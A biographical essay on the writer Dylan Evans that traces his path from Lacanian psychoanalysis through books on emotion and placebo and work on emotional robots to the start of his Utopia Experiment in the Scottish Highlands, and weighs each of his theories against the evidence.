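# The career of Dylan Evans, from Lacanian psychoanalysis to risk intelligence

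## Training in Lacanian psychoanalysis and leaving it, 1992 to 1997

Dylan Evans, born in Bristol in 1966, is a British writer and former academic who has worked on psychoanalysis, emotion, the placebo effect, robots and the estimation of probabilities. He studied Spanish and linguistics at Southampton University, practised as a psychoanalyst in the mid-1990s, and received a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000. He renounced the doctorate in 2024 in protest against the school. *Dylan Evans*, his author page on the science website Edge, lists four university posts after the doctorate: King's College London (2000–2001), the University of Bath (2001–2003), the University of the West of England (2003–2006) and University College Cork (2008–2011). He was a research fellow in philosophy at King's and a research officer in evolutionary robotics at Bath, according to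 HarperCollins' *Dylan Evans Books & Biography*. Between the last two posts he ran an experimental community in the Scottish Highlands, and he later founded Projection Point, a company that trains businesses to judge risk. His main books are *An Introductory Dictionary of Lacanian Psychoanalysis* (1996), *Introducing Evolutionary Psychology* (1999), *Emotion: The Science of Sentiment* (2001), *Placebo: The Belief Effect* (2003), *Risk Intelligence* (2012), *Atheism: All That Matters* (2014) and *The Utopia Experiment* (2015).

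The dictionary belongs to a school of thought that Evans has since rejected. Jacques Lacan (1901–1981) was a French psychoanalyst who used linguistics to reinterpret Freud and held that unconscious language shapes behaviour. Evans described his five years with Lacan's ideas in "From Lacan to Darwin", a 2005 essay that Joel Lorenzatti translated into Spanish as *De Lacan a Darwin* (2019). Evans wrote this memoir some years after the events, when he had already changed his mind about Lacan. It was partly a reply to Lacanians who had emailed him in shock or anger on finding that the compiler of their reference book now wrote about evolution.

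### Buenos Aires, London and the dictionary

Evans went to Argentina soon after his first degree and taught English there. He had studied linguistics in Noam Chomsky's tradition of formal grammar and had absorbed the low opinion of Freud then usual in British universities. Buenos Aires surprised him. By his account, the city has more psychoanalysts per head than anywhere else in the world, and psychoanalysis, much of it Lacanian, took up more than 70% of Argentine psychology degrees. He began to wonder whether the British attitude was just a local prejudice.

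In 1992 Evans joined a group of Argentine analysts who met every week to read Lacan. He expected a fair exchange in which they explained Freud and he explained linguistics. But Lacan's linguistics came mostly from the Swiss scholar Ferdinand de Saussure, whose work Evans had encountered only in literary theory classes, so he had little to offer. By then he was already hooked. Lacan's seminars moved from Sophocles to Kant to a clinical case to a statue by Bernini, with no concessions to beginners, and the group spent much of its time tracking down the references. However much they read, the real message seemed to lie a little further on, and Evans thinks this made the seminars addictive.

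Evans's dictionary began as a laptop file of quotations in which Lacan used his favourite terms. Evans added explanations and cross-references, and after about a year he saw that the file could become a reference book. The dictionary came out in 1996, with more than 200 entries covering Lacan's own vocabulary, his use of ordinary psychoanalytic terms and the sources of both in Freud, Saussure and Hegel. *Dylan Evans*, an entry in the Lacanian wiki No Subject, includes a description of the dictionary that stresses the clinical setting of Lacan's ideas.

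Lacanians have kept using the dictionary. In LacanOnline's *Three Non-Lacanian Authors That Every Lacanian Should Read*, Owen Hewitson calls it "still unsurpassed" as far as he knows, and ranks it with Laplanche and Pontalis's standard dictionary of psychoanalysis in general. His one reservation, which he traces partly to Lacan himself, is that a dictionary divides Lacan's thought into neat parts that it may not have.

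Evans's job in Argentina ended in December 1993. Back in Britain he found only one recognised Lacanian training body, the Centre for Freudian Analysis and Research. He already had a diploma in psychoanalysis from the University of Buenos Aires and more than a year with an analyst there, but the centre made him start its course from the beginning. For two years he took its classes, studied for a master's degree in psychoanalytic studies at the University of Kent, and travelled to Paris once a month for his own analysis. On each trip he had six or seven sessions in two or three days. By 1996 he was treating his own patients, some privately and some in the psychiatry department of a public hospital in south London.

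### Three of Lacan's ideas

Lacan's idea of the mirror stage began with a comparison between species. The French psychologist Henri Wallon reported in 1931 that human infants and young chimpanzees both start to recognise their reflections at around six months. The infants lean in, fascinated, and move their limbs to see how the image follows, but the chimpanzees soon look elsewhere. Lacan took this difference as a sign of a basic human tendency to be captivated by images, including one's own, and he called the world of such captivation "the imaginary".

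The symbolic order is Lacan's name for the language that underlies the images. Evans explains it by analogy with Marx, who held that economic forces produce ideology and are concealed by it. For Lacan, linguistic forces have the same relation to the imaginary. In his view, an unconscious web of words and phrases drives a person's behaviour, and the only way to escape the illusions of the imaginary is to find the words that shaped them. Treatment therefore becomes a kind of linguistic analysis. An analyst of this school treating a phobia pays less attention to the patient's mental picture of the feared thing than to the words the patient uses to talk about it.

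The "subject supposed to know" is the analyst as the patient sees him, someone with secret knowledge about the meaning of what the patient says. The analyst has no such knowledge but does not say so, because Lacan thought that a patient could learn this only by living through the disappointment. Over the treatment, the patient loses faith in the analyst and discovers that nobody else has the key to his life.

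This last idea has drawn heavy criticism. The Belgian psychologist Van Rillaer (2017), in *Un déconverti du lacanisme*, writes that Evans was shocked to see analysts encouraging a patient's credulity. He also cites the French writer François George, who compares the analyst to a card player who supposedly holds four aces in a game where the rule is never to ask to see them. In his own essay, Evans first explains Lacan's reason for the practice without objecting to it, and later uses the concept against Lacan.

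### Doubts in the consulting room and at Buffalo

Evans remembers no single moment when he stopped believing in Lacan's ideas. Writing the dictionary did much to weaken his belief, because defining the terms forced him to look for one consistent meaning behind each. He decided that Lacan's obscure language "did not hide a deeper meaning", in the English wording that Freud Quotes' *Dylan Evans* (2016) reproduces, but simply expressed confused thinking. He had written in the book's preface that he wanted to open Lacan to outside criticism, and he later found it ironic that the first critic it produced was himself. Most of the examples in the essay, however, show Lacan changing his mind over forty years, which a theorist can do without contradicting himself at any one time.

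His experience with patients mattered as much. He says that whenever he helped somebody, he had put the theory aside and "simply responded out of intuition, empathy, or common sense" (quoted in prole1917's *From Lacan to Darwin, by Dylan Evans*, 2020, a blog post with long extracts from the English text). Following his training rarely helped and often left people confused and upset. His own analysis also suggested that the theory wasn't what helped. He found analysis much less satisfying in Paris than in Buenos Aires, and attributed the difference to the analysts' personalities, since the theory was the same.

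At lunch with colleagues from other schools of therapy, Evans also noticed that each was sure their own method was best, yet their patients seemed to recover at about the same rate. He concluded that it was unethical to keep treating people with a method he doubted, and he gradually gave up clinical work.

This is weak evidence about Lacanian therapy. It is one therapist's recollection, without case records or follow-up, and Evans himself judged who had been helped. His two observations are also slightly in tension. If Lacanian technique harmed his patients, they should have recovered less often than his colleagues' patients, unless he was already setting the technique aside most of the time. Equal recovery rates are evidence against every school's claim to be the best, not only Lacan's.

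Evans also stopped publishing on Lacan only gradually. His article *Historicism and Lacanian theory* appeared in the journal *Radical Philosophy* in autumn 1996, and a chapter of his on a Lacanian concept came out as late as 1998.

He hoped that a doctorate would settle his doubts. No respectable psychology department in Britain or the United States was interested in Lacan, so he went to the State University of New York at Buffalo, where a prominent Lacanian scholar taught comparative literature. He planned a rigorous philosophical study of whether the inconsistencies in Lacan's work could be repaired. According to Evans, neither his supervisor nor his fellow students much cared whether Lacan was consistent or correct. They thought worrying about the factual accuracy of his work was as silly as worrying about the accuracy of a poem or a symphony. They valued it for the new readings of literature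 it made possible.

Evans thought they had misunderstood Lacan's whole project. Lacan discussed plays and paintings to explain clinical concepts to other clinicians, and he objected to people turning psychoanalysis into a general method of interpretation. The history of Lacan's reception in English supports Evans at least on the gap between literary readings of Lacan and clinical practice. In *Lacan the Charlatan*, the literary scholar Peter Mathews (2020) draws on David Macey's work to show that journals of politics, literature and film brought Lacan to English-speaking readers, far from any clinic, while the British psychoanalytic establishment stayed hostile or indifferent.

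Evans left Buffalo and in 1997 moved to the philosophy department at the LSE, where he took up evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a set of capacities shaped by natural selection. Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientific theories must be open to refutation, had founded the department, and people there wanted evidence for everything. Evans says he realised with embarrassment that he had never asked what the evidence for psychoanalysis was. But he also says that the lack of outside confirmation had become plain to him while he was writing the dictionary. He had probably seen the gap then and only learned at the LSE how much it mattered. When he asked Lacanian friends what the evidence was, they smiled and asked him what truth was.

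### The charge that Lacan made Freud untestable

The essay's main theoretical argument is about what Lacan did with biology, and its best example is the mirror stage. Lacan presented the idea in 1936 at the International Psychoanalytic Association's congress in Marienbad. Evans pictures an astonished audience, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Lacan*, the association's president, Ernest Jones, cut the talk short. The mirror stage was then a phase of biological maturation. It was defined by an age, a behaviour and a difference between humans and chimpanzees, so a researcher could put chimpanzees in front of mirrors and find that Wallon had been wrong about them. Psychologists did take up mirror tests with chimpanzees in the 1970s, in a version that the American Gordon Gallup had devised to look for self-awareness.

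Evans credits Lacan for drawing on research on animals. Few psychologists in 1936 thought that animals could teach them anything about people, and ethology, the science of animal behaviour, was just beginning. Lacan was still citing experiments on pigeons and locusts in 1949 to support his view of the power of images.

By the early 1950s, Lacan had broadened the mirror stage from a moment in a child's life into what Evans's dictionary calls "a permanent structure of subjectivity". A permanent structure has no age of onset and implies nothing definite about how an infant or a chimpanzee will behave in front of a mirror, so a surprising result from either would not count against it. The new claim kept the name and prestige of the original observation, but that observation could no longer support or undermine it.

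Evans argues that after 1953, the year he announced a "return to Freud", Lacan repeatedly reinterpreted Freud's biological ideas as non-biological ones. Freud's death instinct made no biological sense, but instead of dropping it, Lacan declared that it had never been a matter of biology. He complained that Freud's English translator had used "instinct" instead of "drive", which would have kept human desire distinct from animal behaviour. He also turned the phallus into a cultural symbol. Evans sees in this the influence of the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who drew a sharp line between nature and culture. On Evans's account, Freud's biological claims were wrong but could be disproved by evidence, whereas Lacan's version of Freud was "completely untestable", in words quoted by prole1917.

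Evans tells a similar story about Lacan and computing. In 1955 Lacan lectured on cybernetics, explaining binary code and logic gates and urging his listeners to think of the mind as processing information, but he soon lost interest. He later filled his work with formulas. Evans, citing the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont, says that these formulas break elementary rules of mathematics and that Lacan wanted only the look of formal rigour. Two anecdotes about Lacan's meeting with Chomsky in 1975 are weak evidence about the theory. In the one Evans repeats, Lacan came away saying that if this was science, he would rather be a poet. In the other, relayed by Mathews, Lacan told his hosts that he thought with his feet, Chomsky took him for a madman, and a friend spent years insisting that it had been a metaphor.

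### Objections, and Mathews's reply

Evans's charge that Lacan's theory is untestable has force only if Lacan was making factual claims, and the Buffalo scholars denied that he was. If his writings only suggest ways to read novels, it is no fault that no experiment could refute them. But this defence abandons Lacan's own claim to be on the side of science, and it doesn't cover the therapists in Paris and Buenos Aires who treat people with his methods. A therapist who uses the theory to decide what to say to a patient with panic attacks is relying on it to be right about something. Evans's argument is therefore strong against the use of Lacan's theory in therapy, but mostly doesn't apply to its use in literary criticism.

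Evans also says that Lacan's ideas fail in both the clinic and the seminar room because they are "predicated on a false theory of human nature". This is hard to square with his charge that the ideas are untestable, since evidence cannot show an untestable claim to be false. Both charges can hold only if they apply to different parts of the theory. The sharp division between humans and other animals might be the false part, and the reinterpretation of Freud built on it the untestable part. That is a reasonable reading of the essay, but Evans does not make the distinction himself.

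One reader commenting at LacanOnline objects that Evans assumes science can examine every phenomenon, even though philosophers of mind admit they cannot yet explain consciousness. Evans may assume this, but his case doesn't depend on it, because ordinary research can test whether patients get better, whatever the truth about consciousness.

Mathews devotes a chapter to Evans as one of several accusers who have called Lacan a charlatan, and he reads Evans's break with Lacan as part of a longer struggle with authority. Evans decided at 20 to become a priest but soon lost his faith. He then turned to Lacan, and later to the Scottish community. Mathews argues that each time Evans set out to be strictly scientific but gave in to an attraction to power that he did not acknowledge. He considers Evans's scientific case against Lacan an example of what Lacan called "university discourse", roughly,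 speech in which someone claims neutral knowledge without mentioning the authority behind it. He thinks Evans's problem with authority outlasted the break.

This is plausible in places as biography. Evans went quickly from one circle of admired speakers to another, and he recalls the intellectual fervour of the evolutionary lectures at the LSE with something like his old enthusiasm for Lacan's seminars. He had also considered such a diagnosis himself. He describes anguished periods when he wondered whether his doubts came from a repressed wish, or from the resistance to treatment that analysts expect of their patients. He eventually decided that argument and evidence had moved him. He also asks whether Lacan's followers had cast Lacan as the "subject supposed to know", so that the "cure" would be to see that Lacan knew no more than anyone else.

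Mathews's reading does not answer the objection about evidence, because someone can reject a theory out of resentment towards its author and still be right that nothing supports it. Mathews complains, with good reason, that critics attack Lacan's character instead of engaging with his ideas, but his diagnosis of Evans is open to the same complaint. The diagnosis also repeats the pattern Evans objected to, because it treats a criticism of the theory as a symptom for the theory to explain. A defender of the later mirror stage would have to name an observation that it rules out, or explain why a theory used on patients does not need to rule anything out.

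## Books on emotion and placebo, and work on robots, 1997 to 2006

When Evans enrolled at the London School of Economics, he did not know that it had become a meeting place for evolutionary psychologists. Helena Cronin organised monthly public talks there, called the Darwin seminars, and academics, writers and journalists filled the lecture halls to hear speakers such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Evans recalls that he arrived with a theory he knew was badly flawed and had nothing to replace it with. The seminars gave him a second theory, so he could ask which of the two fitted the evidence better.

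Evans was drawn to evolutionary psychology partly because its proponents wanted a single science of behaviour founded on biology. For much of the twentieth century, most anthropologists and sociologists, and many psychologists, had studied culture as though biology had no bearing on it. Evans published an introduction to evolutionary psychology in 1999. He was still interested in a question from his Lacanian years, whether biological and computational theories could deal with emotion and subjectivity or whether that required psychoanalysis. He wrote his doctorate on emotion.

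### Emotion as interruption

In *Rethinking Emotion*, Evans (2000) argued that three later groups of cognitive scientists could all keep the core of the field's older approach, and that a researcher could combine their ideas. Cognitive scientists treat the mind as a kind of computer and try to understand it by designing artificial minds. From about 1950 to 1980, most of them ignored evolution, assumed that thinking happens entirely inside the head, and modelled the mind as a machine that moves between separate states, as a digital computer does. Each of the three later groups rejected one of these habits.

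Evans used emotion as his test case. Earlier researchers had built computer models in which a given input produced a description of an emotion, but these offered no way to tell an emotion from a thought. Evans's alternative was the "interruption theory", on which a creature has a top layer that reasons and several lower mechanisms, such as one for anger, each with its own threshold. When something pushes a mechanism past its threshold, the mechanism briefly takes control of behaviour, and that period of control is the emotional episode. For example, a man adding up his bills stops when he smells smoke.

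The psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already called emotions "interrupt systems" in 1967, as the philosopher Madeleine Ransom points out in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*. So the thesis was novel more for combining three approaches than for its basic idea, and the combination was uneven. Evans concluded that one of the approaches, which describes the mind with continuous equations, had mostly rhetorical value for cognitive science. He also admitted that he had no detailed account of how the interrupting mechanisms work.

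### The search hypothesis

Evans went on to ask how emotions might help reasoning as well as interrupt it, and gave his answer in a 2002 article in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. He returned to the subject in a chapter of *Emotion, Evolution, and Rationality* (2004), a book he edited with Pierre Cruse. Bremer writes in a review of the same title that the book came out of a conference at King's College London, held as part of a research project called "The function of the emotions".

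A person trying to choose rationally could go on weighing consequences forever, because each consequence has consequences of its own. Evans called this the search problem. He built on the work of the philosopher Ronald de Sousa and the neurologist Antonio Damasio. De Sousa had argued that emotions spare people from paralysis by making some considerations stand out. Damasio thought that feelings left by past experience mark some options as good or bad early in deliberation.

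Evans represented the problem as a search tree, a device he took from Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell. The options form the first row of branches, their consequences form the second, and so on without limit. A reasoner can keep the tree small with a strategy for choosing which branch to follow next and a test of whether the result at each new branch is acceptable. Evans hypothesized that emotions supply both, with different strategies and tests for different problems. The test works roughly as Damasio proposed. The reasoner drops an option if the thought of its consequence feels bad enough, and chooses it and stops searching if the thought feels good enough.

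Suppose a woman can book a dental appointment for Tuesday or Thursday, but Tuesday would mean cancelling lunch with a friend. She could ask whether the friend would mind, whether he would tell other people, and what they would think of her. Instead she feels a pang of guilt at the thought of cancelling and books Thursday. One of Damasio's patients, known as Eliot, had damage to the front of his brain after surgery and could not do this. In *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?*, Majeed recounts how Eliot laboriously weighed the pros and cons of possible dates for his next appointment. Eliot had such trouble managing his time that he could not hold down a regular job.

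The dental appointment also illustrates the main objection. The woman stopped when she felt guilty, but if she had thought one step further, she might have remembered that her friend wanted to move the lunch anyway. Ransom complains that Evans never explains how an emotion could determine which branch to explore first, or how strong a feeling has to be before the search should end. She considers a rule he could use, which is to start with the option that stirs the strongest feeling. This works when the option already carries a feeling from past experience. Otherwise, the woman has to think through the consequences to find out how she feels, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

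Ransom suggests a threshold for stopping the search that rises with the importance of the decision, perhaps as measured by strength of feeling. A person who gets worked up about trifles would then search far too long over them. Some anxious people do this, so the suggestion may be good psychology, but it makes emotion seem less helpful to reasoning.

Ransom also objects that people make many decisions without feeling anything about them, and that patients with Eliot's kind of brain damage do well in the laboratory on moral and social problems that don't involve themselves. People can apparently end at least some searches, then, without these feelings. What someone feels about a thing also often depends on the situation. A knife that is useful in the kitchen is frightening in a stranger's hand, so a reasoner has to recognise the situation before the right feeling can arise. Ransom concludes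 that emotions are at best one rule of thumb among several.

Evans could accept much of this. He had offered the hypothesis as an account of what emotions typically do, not as a definition of emotion, so a few unemotional decisions would not refute it. He also held that nobody could evaluate it without first choosing a specific theory of what emotions are. That position is candid but awkward for a critic of untestable theories, because the hypothesis rules out very little until someone chooses one. In his reply, *One theory to fit them all* (2005), the psychologist Yaniv Hanoch accepted the basic analysis but doubted that a single search theory was adequate, and thought Evans should have written about feeling instead of emotion.

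Majeed also discusses a problem raised by the philosopher Karen Jones. If emotions are fast because they ignore most of what a person knows, they may suit the dangers our ancestors faced but be of little use in a modern office. Majeed replies that the mechanisms behind emotions can use some of what a person has learned and still keep much of their speed. If that is right, the woman's guilt could reflect what she knows about this particular friend, but that would still not explain why she should stop thinking at that point.

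### Emotion: The Science of Sentiment

Evans made the case for emotion to general readers in *Emotion: The Science of Sentiment* (2001). Its five chapters cover whether emotions are innate or cultural, how they relate to reason, how people alter their moods (from meditation to cocaine), what emotions contribute to thinking, and emotion in artificial intelligence. Evans argues that people have emotions because emotions helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Guilt, for example, is an advantage because people trust those who are known to have a conscience. Anger helps people get ahead, and envy pushes groups towards equality by leading those who have less to demand a larger share.

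In *Emotion*, a 2001 review, the philosopher Havi Carel found the survey of experiments fascinating but the explanations thin. She objected that they were made up after the fact, by taking whatever emotions people have and finding a use for them. She asked what use depression or a broken heart could have, and why revenge is common only in certain political climates if it lies deep in our biology. Her question about revenge is less damaging than it looks, because an inherited tendency can depend on circumstances, but it does show how much of the explanation is still missing. Her objection that the explanations are made up afterwards is harder to answer. Evans would need predictions that could have failed, and "guilt makes people trustworthy" is not one until somebody says what a population without guilt would look like.

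### Placebo and the acute phase response

In *Placebo: The Belief Effect* (2003), Evans made a more specific claim that doctors could test. Biographical accounts differ on whether the book won the British Medical Association's book competition that year or was only shortlisted.

Evans began by challenging Henry Beecher's influential 1955 paper, which had persuaded many doctors that about a third of patients respond to placebos, whatever their illness. He thought the paper seriously flawed and believed that far fewer conditions respond. The doctor Anthony Campbell (2002), in *Placebo*, summarises these as pain and inflammation, including peptic ulcers, together with depression and anxiety. Evans denied that placebos could cure cancer. He also excluded heart disease, according to *Placebo*, a description by the bookseller Better Read.

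Evans then looked for a common feature of the conditions that respond to placebos, and chose the acute phase response. This is the body's early reaction to injury or infection, with inflammation, greater sensitivity to pain, lethargy, apathy and loss of appetite. It is useful for a while because an animal that rests and protects a wound is more likely to recover. Evans proposed that when a patient believes a treatment will work, the brain acts through the nervous system on the immune system and damps down the response, so the swelling goes down and the patient feels better. In his account, placebos would fail against cancer because suppressing this response does nothing to a tumour.

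Campbell objects that cancers occasionally disappear without treatment, perhaps because of the immune system, and that a theory linking belief to immunity should allow for this. But Evans's mechanism suppresses part of the immune system, and a tumour that shrinks under immune attack would need something closer to the opposite. His exclusion of cancer is therefore consistent with his theory.

Evans also applied the idea to his former profession. In the 1990s he had treated a man for panic attacks by giving him a psychoanalytic explanation of them, and had taken the man's recovery as confirmation of the theory. In *Placebo* he suggests that the recovery was a coincidence or came from the man's belief in the explanation. The story fits poorly with his later recollection that he helped patients only when he put Lacan aside. He extended the argument to psychotherapy in general and to alternative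 medicine, and called acupuncture "probably a pure placebo".

This account relies heavily on belief, but a 1965 trial challenges it. Doctors at Johns Hopkins University told 15 anxious patients that their pills were sugar, and 13 improved. Campbell suggests that the patients may have assumed the doctors were lying. The trial as he describes it can't settle the matter, because anxious people often improve over time anyway.

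Henry McQuay, professor of pain relief at Oxford, reviewed the book in *Bit of faith to make you feel better?* (Times Higher Education, 2004). He recommended it as the place to start on the subject but disliked the proposed mechanism, which he thought relied on "pretty tenuous biochemistry and immunology". He also thought Evans digressed too readily into intriguing results from small trials, where chance produces much of the variation. McQuay had once taken part in a pain experiment and was constipated for a week afterwards, convinced that he had received morphine, when he had actually received the placebo. This is only an anecdote, but if belief did cause the constipation, it is unlikely to have done so by suppressing inflammation.

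### What the trials found

Most evidence for placebos has the same weakness as Beecher's. Researchers compare patients before and after taking a dummy pill, but people tend to join trials when they feel worst, and many would have improved without the pill. A fair test needs a third group that gets neither the drug nor the dummy pill.

In *Is the Placebo Powerless?*, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2001) reviewed 130 trials that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or no treatment, 114 of which had usable results. In the 32 with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had started smoking again, placebos made no significant difference. In the 82 that measured outcomes on a scale, placebo patients did better by 0.28 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect was larger when patients rated themselves (0.36) than for objective measures such as blood pressure (0.12, not statistically significant).

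The results for Evans's list were mixed:

| Condition | Trials | Patients | Placebo against no treatment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 27 | 1,602 | 0.27 standard deviations better (0.15 to 0.40 better) |
| Anxiety | 6 | 257 | 0.06 standard deviations better (0.31 better to 0.18 worse) |
| Depression | 3 | 152 | relative risk of a bad outcome 1.03 (0.78 to 1.34) |

The benefit for pain was 6.5 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. There was no significant benefit for depression or anxiety, although the trials were too few and small to rule out an effect on anxiety as large as the one on pain. Even the result for pain may be an overestimate, because untreated patients know they are getting nothing, and patients on a placebo may report improvement to please the investigator.

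In 2010 Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche updated the work for the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, they analysed results from 202 trials covering 60 conditions and rated only 16 of the trials as having a low risk of bias. They now found that placebos had a small but statistically significant effect on yes-or-no outcomes, with about 93 bad outcomes among patients given placebos for every 100 among untreated patients. They concluded that placebos do not have important clinical effects in general but can influence what patients report, especially about pain and nausea. Among the trials of pain, including the better ones, the effect ranged from negligible to clinically important.

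This is a problem for Evans's argument, because he inferred his mechanism, the acute phase response, from a list of conditions that respond to placebos. If depression and anxiety come off the list, a common mechanism has much less to explain, and a process in the nervous system that affects only pain might explain what remains equally well.

*Placebo effects in randomized trials of pharmacological and neurostimulation interventions* (2024), a larger and more recent review, pools 20 earlier analyses covering 1,691 trials and 261,730 patients with mental disorders. Its results partly fit Evans's view but cannot confirm it, because they measure change within the placebo groups and so include any recovery that would have happened anyway. Patients on placebos improved greatly in depression (1.10 standard deviations) and generalised anxiety disorder (1.85), and much less in schizophrenia (0.33).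 Depression often lifts by itself and schizophrenia seldom does, which could produce the same pattern without any effect of belief. Patients with restless legs syndrome also improved greatly (1.41), although that condition was not on Evans's list.

*Placebo effects improve sickness symptoms and drug efficacy during systemic inflammation* (Schmidt, Reinold and colleagues, 2025) reports a German experiment that comes closer to testing the mechanism. The researchers injected 124 healthy volunteers with a small dose of bacterial toxin, which causes a few hours of inflammation, aches and low mood. Each volunteer had first swallowed either ibuprofen or a dummy capsule. A doctor told half of them that they were getting an effective anti-inflammatory drug, and the rest that they had an even chance of getting a sugar pill. Those told they were getting the drug felt less ill and less anxious or depressed,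 even if their capsule was a dummy, but their blood showed no corresponding change in markers of inflammation.

So belief relieved the symptoms that interested Evans, but apparently without reducing the inflammation behind them. One brief experiment on healthy people cannot show what happens in chronic illness, and the volunteers scored their own symptoms. Still, Evans's theory predicts a fall in inflammation under these conditions, and Schmidt and colleagues did not find one.

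There is some evidence for a narrower version of the idea. *Psycho-Neuro-Endocrine-Immunological Basis of the Placebo Effect*, a 2022 review, describes immune suppression through conditioning, in which the body learns to associate a harmless cue with a drug and later reacts to the cue alone. If so, the brain can influence immunity, but this requires repeated experience of a drug, not just being convinced by a doctor. In preliminary findings from *Predictive biomarkers of placebo response in patients with cancer*, a 2026 analysis, patients who started with higher levels of inflammatory molecules got less relief from a placebo. If placebos worked by reducing inflammation, one might have expected these patients to benefit most, although severe inflammation could also be harder to suppress.

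### Robots with emotions

While he was writing about placebos, Evans moved from philosophy into robotics. After his year at King's he worked at the University of Bath on evolutionary robotics, in which engineers generate many robot designs or control programs, keep those that perform best, vary them and repeat. He then became Senior Lecturer in Intelligent Autonomous Systems at the University of the West of England. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Dylan Evans* lists two related publications that he co-wrote. *The evolution of optimism* uses a computer model of many interacting agents to study how a bias in human judgement might be adaptive. *Robot Thought* describes a public discussion event for families about robots.

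The move followed from his thesis, in which Evans had argued that researchers would learn a great deal about emotion by building machines that could "feel happy or sad". On the interruption theory, a robot has an emotion when one of its lower mechanisms takes control from the layer that plans. He also explained how such a machine could have moods. An irritable robot's anger mechanism would have a lower threshold, start faster and take longer to switch off. Tiredness could lower the threshold too, as it does in people.

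Evans's example of a working program was Cathexis, which Juan Velasquez had developed at MIT. It is a network in which every emotion is always present at some intensity. That intensity depends on the emotion's previous level, which fades over time, as well as on events and the other emotions. Joy, for example, can inhibit distress and encourage hope. Evans liked the varying intensities but pointed out that an ordinary digital program could imitate them.

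All of this defines emotion by its effect on behaviour. It leaves open whether a robot would feel anything, even though Evans wrote of machines that "feel". A robot vacuum cleaner that stops cleaning when its battery runs low also has a mechanism that interrupts its task, but few people would call it frightened. To rule out emotion in the vacuum cleaner, Evans would need the detailed account of the mechanisms that he admitted he didn't have.

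In the thesis, he was mostly interested in what artificial intelligence could teach psychologists. He thought that neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, had a clear advantage only in recognising patterns. That no longer holds, since the language models that now write software and solve mathematical problems are neural networks. He also doubted that neural networks could explain much about the mind, because nobody could say which part of a network did what. Researchers are still working on that problem. He made his best-known argument about the dangers of AI in 2015, long after he had given up robotics. He left the university in July 2006 to start the Utopia Experiment.

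## The Utopia Experiment in Scotland and the book about it

The idea dated from September 2005. Evans recounts in his 2015 memoir, *The Utopia Experiment*, that the British Council had invited him to Mexico to give informal talks about robotics, and he stayed an extra week to see the Maya ruins of the Yucatán. At the top of a pyramid at Uxmal, a guide asked him why anybody would want a machine with feelings. Evans gave his usual answer, that robots could keep lonely old people company. The guide asked why the old people couldn't keep each other company. Evans had no good reply, and he was already struggling to say what his robots were for.

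The ruins also made him think about what had happened to the Maya. In his telling, they cleared forest to feed their growing cities, the clearing reduced rainfall during a two-hundred-year drought, and famine and civil war followed. He thought the modern world was in the same position. There were six and a half billion people in 2005, and forecasters expected more than nine billion by 2050. He recognised that a global civilisation can send help from one region to another, but thought that its connections also spread problems. Supermarkets held perhaps three meals for each customer, and suppliers kept so little in stock that a single failure could stop a whole supply chain. Hurricane Katrina had just brought looters and troops onto the streets of American cities.

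These are ways a collapse could happen, but they are little help in estimating how probable one is. Evans relied partly on Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population must outgrow the food supply, but farmers have since fed a population several times larger.

Evans also had a worry closer to his own job. He told The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, that people might depend on machines so heavily that they could no longer switch them off. He was also reading the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who attacked technology experts in the United States for 17 years. According to the Irish Examiner's *Book review*, Evans was troubled to find his own dislike of industrial life in the manifesto, though he did not share Kaczynski's taste for violence.

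In Workshy Fop's *Hell is Other People* (2015), a blog interview, Evans says that when he started the experiment in 2006, he thought there was a 50% chance of a global collapse by 2016. But Off-Grid's *Utopia*, a call for volunteers posted about a month before he left his job, describes him as convinced that the collapse would come around 2040. These forecasts conflict. He may have come to expect the collapse sooner as he became more involved. According to Workshy Fop's *The Utopia Experiment* (2015), a review on the same blog, he gave the 50% figure at a conference during the experiment, and he may have later remembered it as the belief he started with.

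### The plan

Evans wrote a story for the volunteers to read before they arrived. In the story, power cuts and epidemics weaken Britain and other rich countries, and then a hurricane hits New York on 30 September 2012. The insurance claims set off a financial panic, the supermarkets empty within a day, and most of the people who flee the cities die of cold, hunger or disease. By 2025 the survivors in one rural community have cleaner air, fitter bodies and more time for their children than before. The volunteers were to continue the story by living it. Evans intended it as fiction, not a forecast. He chose the hurricane's date because it was the day after his birthday, in the year when the Maya supposedly expected the world to end.

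Evans told The Press and Journal that he had expected people to end up happier without technology once they had solved the practical problems of survival. Science fiction readers call this a "cosy catastrophe". The experiment was therefore meant to test whether a small group could feed and shelter itself and whether its members would like the life. Evans stressed the first question when he spoke to the press in 2007. The Register's *Intelligent machines expert heads for the hills* (2007) gives the aim as finding out whether self-sufficiency is possible.

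Evans picked the Scottish Highlands because some forecasts predicted that the south of England would become dry and infertile while the Highlands stayed wet and grew warmer. Romay, a friend from his student days, found him a site on her brother's land near Culbokie, on the Black Isle, a peninsula north of Inverness. He rented three acres, including a wooded valley with a stream and a stone potato shed with holes in its roof. An acre of stony scrubland was for crops, though he had never grown anything except one cannabis plant.

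The community had three principles: each member would have a skill or some knowledge to teach the others, everyone would work and nobody would pay, and the experiment would end after eighteen months. Members could stay for anywhere from two weeks to three months. Evans told Times Higher Education that he had Plato's Academy loosely in mind (*When utopia beckons*, 2006). He paid for the whole experiment by selling his cottage in the Cotswolds. More than 300 people applied within a couple of months.

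### The first year on the Black Isle

Evans set up camp in August 2006 with a tent, some cooking equipment and his cat, Socrates. Most of the volunteers were due the following spring, but a few came early. Within two months they had put up two yurts, built a shed and planted their first crops. Usually eight to twelve people lived there at a time, and about fifty stayed over the first year or so. They included a former Royal Marine, a 67-year-old retired biology teacher, a graffiti artist from Belfast and families with young children.

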